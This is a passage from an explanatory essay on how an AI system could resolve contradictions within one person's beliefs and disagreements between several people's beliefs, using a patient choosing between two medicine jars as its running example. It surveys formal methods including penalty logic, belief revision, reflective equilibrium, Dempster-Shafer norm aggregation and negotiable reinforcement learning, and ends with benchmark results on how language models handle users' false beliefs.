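The problem is worse in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the standard argument for this in the twelfth century. Applied to the patient, the argument starts from "I should take B". It follows that either the patient should take B or the AI should smash both jars. But the patient's beliefs also imply that it is false that they should take B, so the AI should smash both jars, and the same steps would also prove that it should not.

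### What contradicts what

Two factual beliefs that contradict each other cannot both be true. A patient who thinks jar A has a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.4 chance of failing has made a mistake, and trial results can show where. The AI needs evidence about the jar, and it doesn't matter which figure the patient is more attached to.

The patient's two normative beliefs conflict only when the doctor prescribes something the patient would not choose, so the patient could follow both for years without noticing a problem. The conflict would end if the doctor offered another medicine, or if the patient chose B after listening to the doctor's reasons.

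A patient who says "I should follow my doctor" and then pours the medicine away acts against a stated belief without logically contradicting it. To find a contradiction, the AI would have to infer a second belief from the behaviour, but the patient may have changed their mind, lost their nerve or never meant what they said. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests using signs such as regret to interpret such behaviour. Someone who says they knew at the time that a decision was wrong is treating it as a mistake, not as a sign of what they value.

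Armstrong also points out that people don't regard every inconsistency as irrational. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't confused. If hearing a high random number makes someone offer more for a product, almost everyone calls that a bias. Armstrong finds it harder to call it a bias when the seller's compliments or insults change the offer, and he considers the change perfectly rational if the whole world is watching. Calling the behaviour irrational therefore depends on a judgement about what should matter to people.

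### Dropping a belief

One way to restore consistency is to look for the largest consistent subsets of the beliefs, where "largest" means that adding back any missing belief would restore the contradiction. The patient's beliefs have three such subsets, each leaving out one belief.

*Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) describes a common method, due to Rescher and Manor, that accepts a conclusion if it follows from every largest consistent subset of the beliefs or, in a looser version, from at least one. The strict version gives no answer about whether the patient should take jar B, while the looser version supports both taking it and not taking it. The strict version does still let the AI act on beliefs that aren't part of the contradiction, such as "I should drink more water", because they belong to every largest consistent subset.

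To choose between the subsets, the AI needs a measure of how much each belief matters. *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex, 2013) develops a method that gives each belief a weight, which is the penalty for giving it up. The AI adds up the weights of the beliefs that each subset leaves out and keeps the subset with the lowest total. Suppose the doctor belief has a weight of 3, the choice belief 2 and the prescription 5.

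| Beliefs kept | Belief dropped | Cost with weights 3, 2 and 5 | Cost with weights 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and prescription | Choice | **2** | 4 |
| Choice and prescription | Doctor | 3 | **3** |
| Doctor and choice | Prescription | 5 | 5 |

With the first set of weights, the AI drops the choice belief and concludes that the patient should take B. Raising the weight of the choice belief from 2 to 4 reverses the result. If the prescription had a weight of only 1, the AI would drop the prescription instead and reason as if the doctor had never prescribed B. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues allow infinite weights for beliefs the AI must not give up, which would suit facts it has checked.

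The result also depends on how the AI records the beliefs. If the patient mentions the choice belief in two conversations and the AI stores it twice with a weight of 2 each time, dropping it removes a total weight of 4, and the patient no longer takes B. If the AI stores the doctor and choice beliefs as one sentence joined by "and", it has to keep both or drop both.

Adding up weights lets several minor beliefs outweigh a major one. Suppose the patient also believes, with a weight of 2, that they should avoid medicines that make them drowsy, and knows that B does. Taking B now goes against two beliefs with a total weight of 4, so the AI drops the doctor belief, which has a weight of 3. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) describes Gerhard Brewka's alternative, which ranks beliefs and keeps as many as it can from the top rank before considering the next. Under Brewka's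 method the doctor belief outranks the other two, so the patient should take B however many minor beliefs count against it.

But where would the numbers come from? Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues mention the trouble that rejecting a belief would cause, its financial cost, and the chance that its source is wrong. If each belief can be mistaken independently of the others, the last of these gives

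weight = ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is the probability that the belief is mistaken. Weights of 3, 2 and 5 then correspond to error probabilities of about 5%, 12% and 0.7%. Since the three beliefs cannot all be right, there is about a 68% chance that only the choice belief is mistaken and a 25% chance that only the doctor belief is. An AI that simply dropped the choice belief would be ignoring a substantial chance of having dropped the wrong one.

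This reading works well for facts. For normative beliefs, it has the same fault as the desire-as-belief thesis, which confuses how sure someone is with how much they care. The patient may be surer about following their doctor but care far more about choosing for themselves. They would probably accept the result if the weights reflected what they cared about, but few people could say whether their independence should get a weight of 2 or 4.

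### Belief revision

The most developed theory of how beliefs should change comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*. It starts with a consistent set of beliefs and examines what happens when a person gives up one belief or learns something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains its two main operations. *Contraction* removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it. The theory defines revision as a contraction followed by an addition:

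K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

K is the original set and p is the new belief.

Before visiting the doctor, the patient holds only the doctor and choice beliefs, which together imply that the doctor will not prescribe anything the patient doesn't choose. To accept the prescription, the patient must first give up that conclusion, and therefore at least one of the two beliefs.

Under the theory, a person should first give up the less *entrenched* belief, meaning the one that is less useful in inquiry or deliberation. Someone who has to choose between a law of nature and a single observation should generally keep the law, because it explains more. If the patient's two beliefs are equally entrenched, the standard method keeps only what the best remaining subsets of beliefs have in common. For a list of the patient's stated beliefs, that means dropping both, so the patient no longer has a view on whether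 to follow the prescription.

Usefulness in explanation is not much help in deciding whether independence matters more than medical advice. The entrenchment is supposed to be the patient's own, so the patient should in principle accept the result. But the best evidence of entrenchment would be what the patient gives up in a conflict like this one, which is what the AI is trying to predict.

In the standard theory, new information always overrides the beliefs it contradicts. That is reasonable for a prescription the AI can read, but less so for a rumour about jar B. Some variants therefore accept new information only if it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts. Others protect a core of beliefs from revision. If both of the patient's normative beliefs were in that core, an AI using the second kind of variant would reject the prescription, however clearly the doctor had written it.

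The patient's beliefs may also be contradictory before the AI meets them. The AI can then use *consolidation*, which removes the most dispensable beliefs until the rest are consistent. This only works if the AI has kept a list of the beliefs the patient holds in their own right. If it has also added everything that follows logically from them, the set contains every possible sentence, and the AI can no longer tell what the patient originally believed.

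Such a list also helps the AI predict how beliefs will change. Suppose two patients both believe that their doctor recommends B and that B is right for them. The first has taken B before, while the second believes that B is right for them if and only if the doctor recommends it. If both learn that the doctor recommends against B, the first can still believe that B is right for them, but the second should now believe that it isn't.

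The theory grew partly out of attempts to model changes in legal codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing between conflicting norms to choosing which beliefs to remove. But researchers have had to modify the theory considerably to apply it to norms, for example by adding dates to handle laws that apply retroactively.

### Rules for conflicting norms

Designers of systems that have to follow norms often resolve conflicts between norms with three simple rules, which give priority to the more specific norm, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, examine the first two formally.

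Their system infers what someone believes from what they say. If a behaviour is obligatory, so is any more general behaviour it involves. For example, someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. A prohibition on a behaviour also covers every more specific form of it, as in Olson and Forbus's earlier system. Later statements can cancel these inferences.

Olson and colleagues prove that the rule favouring specific norms is a "red herring". If someone says "you must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables", the two norms don't conflict, because one can cook something else, even though the specific prohibition seems to win. When two norms do conflict, the later one wins.

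Suppose the patient says "I must not take medicine I haven't chosen" and later says "I must take B". The system treats B as an exception and keeps the prohibition on other unchosen medicines. If the patient says the same things in the opposite order, the prohibition cancels the obligation and the system concludes that they must not take B.

This makes sense if the patient has changed their mind. In an example from Olson and colleagues, someone's sister said weeks ago not to help her cook but now asks for help with the vegetables, and would be annoyed if nobody helped. But a patient who states two lasting principles in the same sentence would be unlikely to accept that the order of the clauses determines what they take. Olson and colleagues also assume that people mean what they say, and leave unreliable and ambiguous statements to future work.

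The rule about authority does not help here, because the patient's two beliefs contradict each other about whether the doctor or the patient has the higher authority.

### Reflective equilibrium

All of these methods work with the beliefs the patient already has, but a person who notices a contradiction may think of something new. The patient might remember being glad to have followed the doctor's advice on antibiotics and glad to have refused a sedative. They might conclude, "I should follow my doctor on what works, but decide for myself which side effects to accept." This principle fits both memories, and it is not one of the original three beliefs.

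The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed justifying rules of inductive logic by adjusting principles and particular judgements to one another in this way. John Rawls later made the approach popular in ethics. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes the result, called reflective equilibrium, as a state of balance between general principles and particular judgements.

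In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the idea into a formal model that a computer can run. The model starts with a person's initial commitments and looks for a theory that fits them and is systematic, meaning that a few principles cover a lot. It then adjusts the commitments to fit the theory better without moving too far from where the person started. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. The model scores a position by

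α₁ × fit between theory and commitments + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness to the initial commitments

where the three weights add up to 1.

Suppose "always follow the doctor" scores 0.6 for fit, 0.9 for systematicity and 0.6 for faithfulness, and the new principle about side effects scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the new principle scores higher overall, 0.8 to 0.7. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, always following the doctor scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. Whoever runs the model chooses these weights, which measure how much simplicity should count in general, not how much the patient cares about each belief. A patient would probably accept the outcome if they had done the thinking themselves, but may not if an AI had done it for them and valued simplicity more than they do.

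Reaching equilibrium also doesn't make beliefs true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that a coherent account must also be connected to fact, and *Understanding* (2026), which applies her work, calls an account without that connection a delusion. A patient who trusts jar A and dismisses every trial as rigged may have coherent beliefs. Elgin thinks such accounts are hard to keep up, though, because the person has to ignore so much that they would normally consider.

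### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong has a different objection to reflective equilibrium. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that it is easiest to reach for someone whose preferences are very simple, or who is indifferent between all options. The search for equilibrium therefore pushes people to give up preferences they have good reason to keep. If people with very different minds all ended up with similar values, he would take this as a sign that the process had discarded much of what it started with.

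He proposes a messier method. An AI would first identify a person's *partial preferences*, which compare only a few possibilities. Someone might prefer to see a film with a friend, for instance, without having a view about anything else. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels. The AI would combine them into one utility function, guided by the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what preferences to have. Where these are weak, default rules would ensure the AI still reached an answer.

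Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies this to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has preferences about where the objects should go, including some about the conveyor belt that carries them. It also has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should count, which is strong enough to reduce the weight of its conveyor belt preferences to zero.

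The AI would treat the patient's doctor belief and choice belief as preferences with weights of 3 and 2. If the patient also wants to be someone who makes their own decisions, with a weight of 2, that desire could raise the choice belief's weight to 4 and lead the AI to withhold B. If the patient instead wants only health to count, with a weight of 2.5, that desire would eliminate the choice belief.

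The toy model also allows for people giving different answers when a question is reworded. The proposal is that a person might want to subtract from each weight its standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. If the doctor belief averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the choice belief averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the adjusted weights are 1.5 and 1.8, so the choice belief prevails even though its average weight is lower.

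By default, Armstrong would add together preferences about the world but combine preferences about a person's identity so that none of them loses too much. Suppose taking B scores 10 for health and 1 for independence, while choosing between two weaker medicines scores 5 for each. Simple addition favours B by 11 to 10. A rule based mainly on each option's lower score favours the weaker medicines. The patient's weights therefore don't determine the choice until someone decides whether independence is part of the patient's identity.

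Armstrong considers contradictions relatively easy to deal with, because very few preferences are exact opposites and a compromise usually exists. He worries more about situations that people have never considered. For example, a patient who believes "I should follow my doctor" may never have had a view on whether this applies when an AI, not a doctor, recommends B.

Armstrong's method, of all these, relies most on what the patient thinks about their own preferences. But this patient believes that they should take only what they choose themselves, so they may reject any answer an AI works out for them, even one they would have reached alone.

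### Leaving contradictions alone

People can have good reasons to keep inconsistent beliefs. In the preface paradox, a careful author believes every claim in a book but also admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. If the book makes 100 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. The author's beliefs have 101 largest consistent subsets, each of which leaves out either the admission in the preface or one claim that is almost certainly true. None of these subsets improves on the author's original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that principles of rational belief revision must work on inconsistent sets, which the standard theory fails to do because it uses classical logic.

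Paraconsistent logics are designed for such cases. In them, a contradiction does not imply every statement. Some of them reject the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, because if P could be both true and false, "not P" would not rule P out. An AI using such a logic could keep all three of the patient's beliefs without concluding that it should smash the jars. This is useful even for an AI that tries to remove contradictions, since no general procedure can find them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which may be worth repairing or studying further, from an absurd one. But the AI would still conclude both that the patient should take B and that they should not, so the patient would have no decision.

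Clearing up contradictions also takes time and effort. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people who discover an inconsistency, but don't know how to fix it or lack the time, may reasonably keep their beliefs and avoid drawing conclusions from the contradiction. A computer can run out of time too. A hundred beliefs have about 10³⁰ subsets, and *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* notes that drawing conclusions from weighted beliefs is intractable, so a long list can take too long to process. An AI that questioned the patient about every inconsistency would also be exhausting. If the doctor usually prescribes what the patient would choose, the AI can leave the patient's beliefs about the doctor and about choice alone until they conflict over a jar.

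If values can be too different to measure on one scale, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, some conflicts may not involve a mistake. The patient may be right to value both their doctor's knowledge and their own independence. If they take B, they still lose something, and they may want a say in how long they take it. An AI that had deleted the choice belief would no longer have a reason to ask. It is better to settle what to do about B and keep both beliefs on record.

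### Asking the patient

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Are Language Models Rational?* that coherence may require people to change contradictory beliefs, but that this requirement doesn't specify how. The patient seems the obvious person to decide. The AI can point out that the two beliefs conflict about B and ask what the patient wants to do. It then doesn't have to invent weights, and the patient can offer a new principle, try to change the prescription or say that they will trust the doctor this time. Asking also respects the choice belief, which the other methods may override before the patient has said anything.

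The answers still need some interpretation. As Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions*, people lie, mislead and have biases, and asking them which of their answers are reliable only produces more answers with the same problems. "Would you rather follow an expert or take a risk?" and "Would you rather decide for yourself or be told?" describe the same choice but will probably get different replies. The AI could ask both questions and tell the patient if the answers conflict.

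Sometimes the patient cannot answer, perhaps because they are unconscious. If B can safely wait until they wake up, the AI should wait. Otherwise, it has to fall back on one of the other methods, and weights the patient gave in an earlier conversation are a better basis than weights its designers chose. Before an operation, a patient could be asked what should happen if the doctor prescribes something they would not have chosen.

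## Conflicts between the beliefs of different people

A patient whose own beliefs conflict can decide which to act on, but asking two people who disagree may only confirm that they disagree. An AI that serves a family, a hospital ward or a country therefore needs a way to reach one decision from many people's beliefs. If it treats those beliefs as normative, it must first find out what they are, which is hard because people don't always say what they think.

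### Working out what a group believes

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) presents a method, developed with Kenneth Forbus, for inferring a group's norms from what its members say. Suppose a visitor to an island wants to know whether people there have to wear shoes in public. A friend who lives on the island whispers in the library that they don't have to. Later, a barista whose boss has just scolded him yells at a customer to put their shoes on.

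Olson and Forbus want any method of combining such remarks to satisfy five axioms:

- It looks for what the speakers agree on, so agreement strengthens a conclusion and disagreement weakens it.
- The order of the remarks makes no difference.
- Nor does the way the hearer groups them, so an AI can add each remark as it hears it.
- Considering the same remark twice has no effect.
- No speaker completely overrides the others.

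When one person's statements conflict, Olson and colleagues give priority to the later one. Order shouldn't matter when different people disagree, because chance determines which islander the visitor meets first.

Bayes' rule would require a starting probability that the islanders insist on shoes, and nobody can observe beliefs the way they observe dice rolls. But the visitor can estimate how likely each speaker is to be sincere by considering how often he or she would speak honestly in the speaker's situation. Most people are honest when whispering to a friend and less so in front of an angry boss. An AI has no such experience, a problem Olson and Forbus leave open.

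They therefore use belief functions, which come from a theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Suppose the visitor gives the friend a reliability of 0.9. With ordinary probabilities, a 0.9 chance that the islanders don't require shoes means a 0.1 chance that they do. With a belief function, the other 0.1 supports neither answer, because the friend's insincerity wouldn't be evidence that shoes are required. The visitor can also assign the 0.9 to "not required" without dividing it between "optional" and "forbidden", both of which fit the friend's words.

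If the barista has a reliability of 0.3, multiplying the figures gives four possibilities.

| | Friend reliable (0.9) | Friend's remark shows nothing (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Barista reliable (0.3)** | Contradiction: 0.27 | Required: 0.03 |
| **Barista's remark shows nothing (0.7)** | Not required: 0.63 | No conclusion: 0.07 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.73. This gives "not required" support of 0.86 and "required" support of 0.04, and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. The method accepts a norm if the average of its support and its maximum possible support is at least 0.9. For "not required", these are 0.86 and 0.96, which average 0.91, so the visitor can conclude that the islanders don't require shoes.

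The rule loses information about disagreement when it discards contradictory evidence. Suppose ten islanders say that shoes aren't required, five say that they are, and each has a reliability of 0.5. The rule discards 97% of the combined evidence as contradictory, and "not required" gets 97% of what is left. The result looks almost unanimous, even though a third of the islanders disagreed. The method assumes that the group has one norm and that anyone who contradicts it is unreliable, so it works poorly when islanders sincerely disagree.

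Olson and Forbus change Dempster's rule in two ways so that it satisfies their axioms. First, they always reserve some doubt, 0.1 by default, about a speaker the hearer would otherwise fully trust. Under the original rule, a friend with a reliability of 1 would completely override what the barista said. Second, they record which remarks have already been used, because the original rule treats a repeated remark as new evidence. If the visitor counted the friend's remark twice, the friend's 0.9 would rise to 0.99.

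Neither change helps the five dissenting islanders, because the visitor already has some doubt about everyone. One person can also still skew the result by making many separate remarks. If the barista yelled at ten customers, "required" would have 77% support, even though the friend disagrees. Olson and Forbus suggest that counting only each person's latest remark would be fairer.

Even an accurate account of a group's norms doesn't show that an AI should follow them. If the islanders believe that people over eighty should go without medicine, an AI that learns this can predict that they will object when it treats an eighty-five-year-old, but it hasn't learned a reason to withhold treatment. Olson and Forbus intend the method for predicting behaviour and correcting immoral beliefs, and warn against letting it guide an AI's actions without safeguards such as their fixed moral prohibitions.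 Olson adds a separate moral reasoner to decide which norms an AI should adopt. An AI has more reason to follow standards that people have negotiated for its role than a summary of their remarks, because the people affected have had a chance to object to the standards.

### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Factual beliefs can cause trouble even when everyone wants the AI to do the same thing. Under the Pareto principle, if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example where this principle seems wrong, although it sounds like the safest rule an AI could follow.

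Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. For a man who thinks he will win with probability p, fighting is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

which is positive only if p is above 5/6. Each man is at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer to fight. But their probabilities add up to at least 1.7, so at least one of them is badly wrong. An AI that served both men and followed the Pareto principle would help to arrange the duel.

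The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, which can arise even when everyone is rational, "spurious unanimity". His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that a shared preference has no authority when people hold it for different reasons.

Something similar could happen with the two jars if the patient and a sicker patient down the hall need one each. The patient wants jar A because they think it works. The daughter also wants the patient to have jar A, but only because she thinks jar B works and should go to the sicker patient. If she shared the patient's beliefs, she would want the sicker patient to have A, and if the patient shared hers, the patient would ask for B. So they both want the patient to have jar A only because they disagree about which jar works and who should get it.

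### Averaging beliefs and wants separately

Gilboa and colleagues keep a narrower version of the Pareto principle. It applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society should be indifferent too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are separate weighted combinations of those of its members:

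P(event) = Σ aᵢ × Pᵢ(event)

U(outcome) = Σ bᵢ × Uᵢ(outcome)

The belief weights aᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, the first gentleman's chance of winning is (0.85 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.5. Whoever wins, the average worth of the outcome to the two men is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, so society prefers no duel. Gilboa and colleagues say only that the two men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that it shouldn't take place.

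A person can have different weights in the two formulas, which is the most useful feature of this result for an AI. A pharmacist's beliefs about jar A could count for far more than the patient's, even if the patient's wants count for more than the pharmacist's. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions it allows negative ones.

People can also agree on a probability only because each lacks information that the other has, a problem that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses under the name "complementary ignorance". Suppose jar B is dangerous for anyone who carries a certain gene and takes a certain herbal remedy. The nurse knows that the patient has the gene, and the daughter knows that the patient takes the remedy. Each thinks there is a 0.1 chance of the other factor, so both put the probability of danger at 0.1, and any average of their probabilities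 is also 0.1. An AI that talked to both of them would know that the danger is certain. It should therefore combine people's information before it averages their probabilities.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that if people have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even if they all share the same set of probabilities.

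### The no-betting condition

An AI may only need to know whether a particular agreement is spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test for this. A change counts as an improvement if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
2. There is some single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it.

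The beliefs in the second condition don't have to be held by anyone. The duel fails this condition because the first man would want to fight only if his chance of winning were above 5/6, and the second would want to fight only if the first man's chance were below 1/6.

A bet on oil prices fails for the same reason. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, while Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Each stakes a dollar and expects to end up with $1.33, but no single probability would let both of them expect more than a dollar. Swapping an apple for a banana is different, because one person can prefer apples and the other bananas without either being mistaken.

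The condition does allow people with different beliefs to share a risk. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts its chance of success at 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at 0.3 and offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million by his estimate. He would want the deal even more if he shared Agnes's belief, so their disagreement isn't what makes it attractive.

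To apply the second condition, an AI needs to know what people value but not what they believe, which is often harder to find out. But the result depends on which possibilities the AI includes. Suppose it adds the possibility that both gentlemen fire into the air and become friends, which each would value at 2. If both were certain of this, both would want the duel, so the duel now passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the possibilities must be chosen carefully. This is a serious weakness for an AI that draws up its own plans, since it could justify almost any plan by imagining a good enough outcome. Gilboa and colleagues also discuss a stricter version that requires the shared probabilities to lie between those people actually hold, which would rule out the friendly outcome if both men thought it impossible.

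Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original condition may also be too narrow when people don't have exact probabilities.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Suppose instead that people with different beliefs agree in advance on how a shared AI will act. Each person judges plans by their own beliefs, and together they want a *Pareto-optimal* plan, meaning that any other plan that is better for one person is worse for someone else. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved what every such plan must look like. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a revised account of the result, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a later version.

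If everyone has the same beliefs, a theorem of Harsanyi's applies, and the AI maximises a sum of their utilities with a fixed weight for each person. If their beliefs differ, the AI has to do two things. It judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it changes the weights as it observes the world:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to what the AI has observed

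For example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and the robot sees that the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

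| What the robot does | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Total with equal weights | Total after seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 | 15 | **27** |
| Gives each of them half | 20 | 20 | **20** | 20 |
| Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

Alice gets the whole cake, and Bob would have got it if it had been green. Before seeing the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from sharing, so both prefer the plan. No fixed weights could produce it. If Alice's weight stayed between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot would always share the cake. Above 2/3 it would always give Alice the whole cake, and below 1/3 it would always give it to Bob.

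In effect, the robot is settling a bet between Alice and Bob. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, Alice's weight would have risen only to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then have scored only 18, so the robot would still have shared it.

Critch says the formula can also be read as describing a robot that behaves as if it were unsure whether Alice is right about both the world and what the robot should pursue, or Bob is right about both. A red cake is then evidence for Alice's wishes as well as her predictions. Critch notes that people often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" like this. The robot doesn't need to believe in such a connection, since people can agree on the plan as a bet. But an AI that took the changing weights as a sign of whose normative beliefs were true would be mistaken, because the colour of a cake has nothing to do with who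 deserves it.

The theorem does little to resolve purely normative disagreements. If the patient and the daughter accept the same figures and disagree only about who should have the last jar, they give every observation the same probability and their weights never change. The outcome then depends on the starting weights, which people have to bargain over. A plan that serves only the patient is also Pareto-optimal, so Critch accepts that Pareto-optimality isn't enough for an acceptable agreement.

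### Is it fair to lose influence for being wrong?

The case for shifting the weights is that everyone agreed to it. Bob knew what Alice believed, kept his own view and accepted a plan that he thought would get him more cake. If he ends up with less, it is because he lost a bet that he could have won. If the robot had refused to settle the bet, both would have expected less cake. Critch is mainly concerned with cases where the stakes are larger, such as two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build their own. If shifting the weights makes sharing more attractive to both, they may avoid a dangerous race.

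The case against starts with the no-betting condition, which rejects agreements like the cake plan. To prefer the plan to sharing, Alice would need the probability of red to be above 2/3, and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. Whatever the colour, the plan produces a total value of 30, whereas sharing produces 40.

The loss of influence may also affect decisions unrelated to the mistake. Suppose the patient and the daughter share an AI that starts by giving them equal weight. The patient is sure that jar A cures each person with probability 0.9, and the daughter is sure that it does so with probability 0.1. Ten people take it and one recovers. The patient's weight is now 1/43,046,721 of the daughter's. The AI uses this weight in everything it decides from then on, including what the patient eats and who may visit, even though being wrong about a medicine doesn't make the patient's comfort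 matter less.

A more open-minded patient would lose less influence. If the patient had thought there was a 10% chance that the daughter's figures were right, the patient's weight could never fall below a tenth of hers, whatever happened to the ten people. The rule therefore takes the most influence from people who are certain and wrong. Some of them are arrogant, but others grew up hearing only one side and would lose influence to people with a better education.

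Agreement in advance is a weaker defence when people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Critch assumes that the people involved know each other's beliefs and don't want to change their own any further. If the daughter had seen trial results that the patient hadn't, she could exploit the patient's ignorance to gain control of the AI. Critch suggests that people in this position might trade information for influence, and adds that a workable scheme would also have to stop them from misreporting their beliefs.

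Gilboa and colleagues consider the reply that adults should be free to act on their own beliefs, even when they bet. They don't find it convincing in general, and they think it fails completely for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. An AI that looks after someone's health or home seems closer to a pension fund than to an adult acting on their own beliefs.

Averaging beliefs and wants separately avoids the problem. When the robot sees the red cake, it can move the belief weights from 0.5 each to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, as Bayes' rule requires, and leave the weights on their wants alone. Alice's predictions then count for more the next time the robot guesses a colour, but she and Bob still share the cake. Similarly, after ten people had taken jar A, the patient would have almost no say in the robot's estimate of how well it works, but as much say as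 before in everything else. But people who wanted to bet would have to give up a plan that they all preferred in advance. That seems reasonable when the bet would put at risk a person's influence over their own care, though two friends who want to bet a cake on its colour could reasonably ask the robot to let them.

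## How current AI systems handle users' false beliefs

Unlike the robot that divides the cake, which knows exactly what Alice and Bob believe, a chatbot has to infer people's beliefs from what they write, and people don't say which of their beliefs are false. To help the patient who trusts jar A, a chatbot has to recognize that trust, keep its own estimate of jar A accurate, and use both well. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

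### Registering what the user believes

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). It starts from 1,000 statements on subjects such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false. In the task most relevant here, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

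A study published in 2025 tested 24 models. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones, while DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average gap between true and false beliefs as 34.3 points for GPT-4o and later models, and 38.6 points for older ones.

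The newer models could tell true statements from false ones about 91% of the time, so they didn't lack knowledge. They corrected the user's false belief instead of confirming that the user held it. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what fraction the user believes is in use. ChatGPT replies that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou objects that advisers need to understand what someone believes before they can tailor their advice. An AI that tells the patient only that jar A rarely works is accurate, but it may not have noted why the patient asked for it.

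Models did much better when the false belief was someone else's. Dolan reports that newer models were right 95% of the time about false beliefs of the form "Mary believes that X", compared with 62.6% for "I believe that X". They could evidently represent a false belief, but often failed to attribute one to the user. Adding "really" to the question, as in "Do I really believe that X?", lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. This may not be entirely a mistake, because in ordinary conversation that question often invites the listener to raise doubts.

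*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models and found that people, like the models, were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the text said "John thinks" than when it only described where he looked.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested how wording affects models' accuracy on the KaBLE task. They gave ten open-weight models the same 1,000 statements with 18 different ways of expressing a belief. On average, the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

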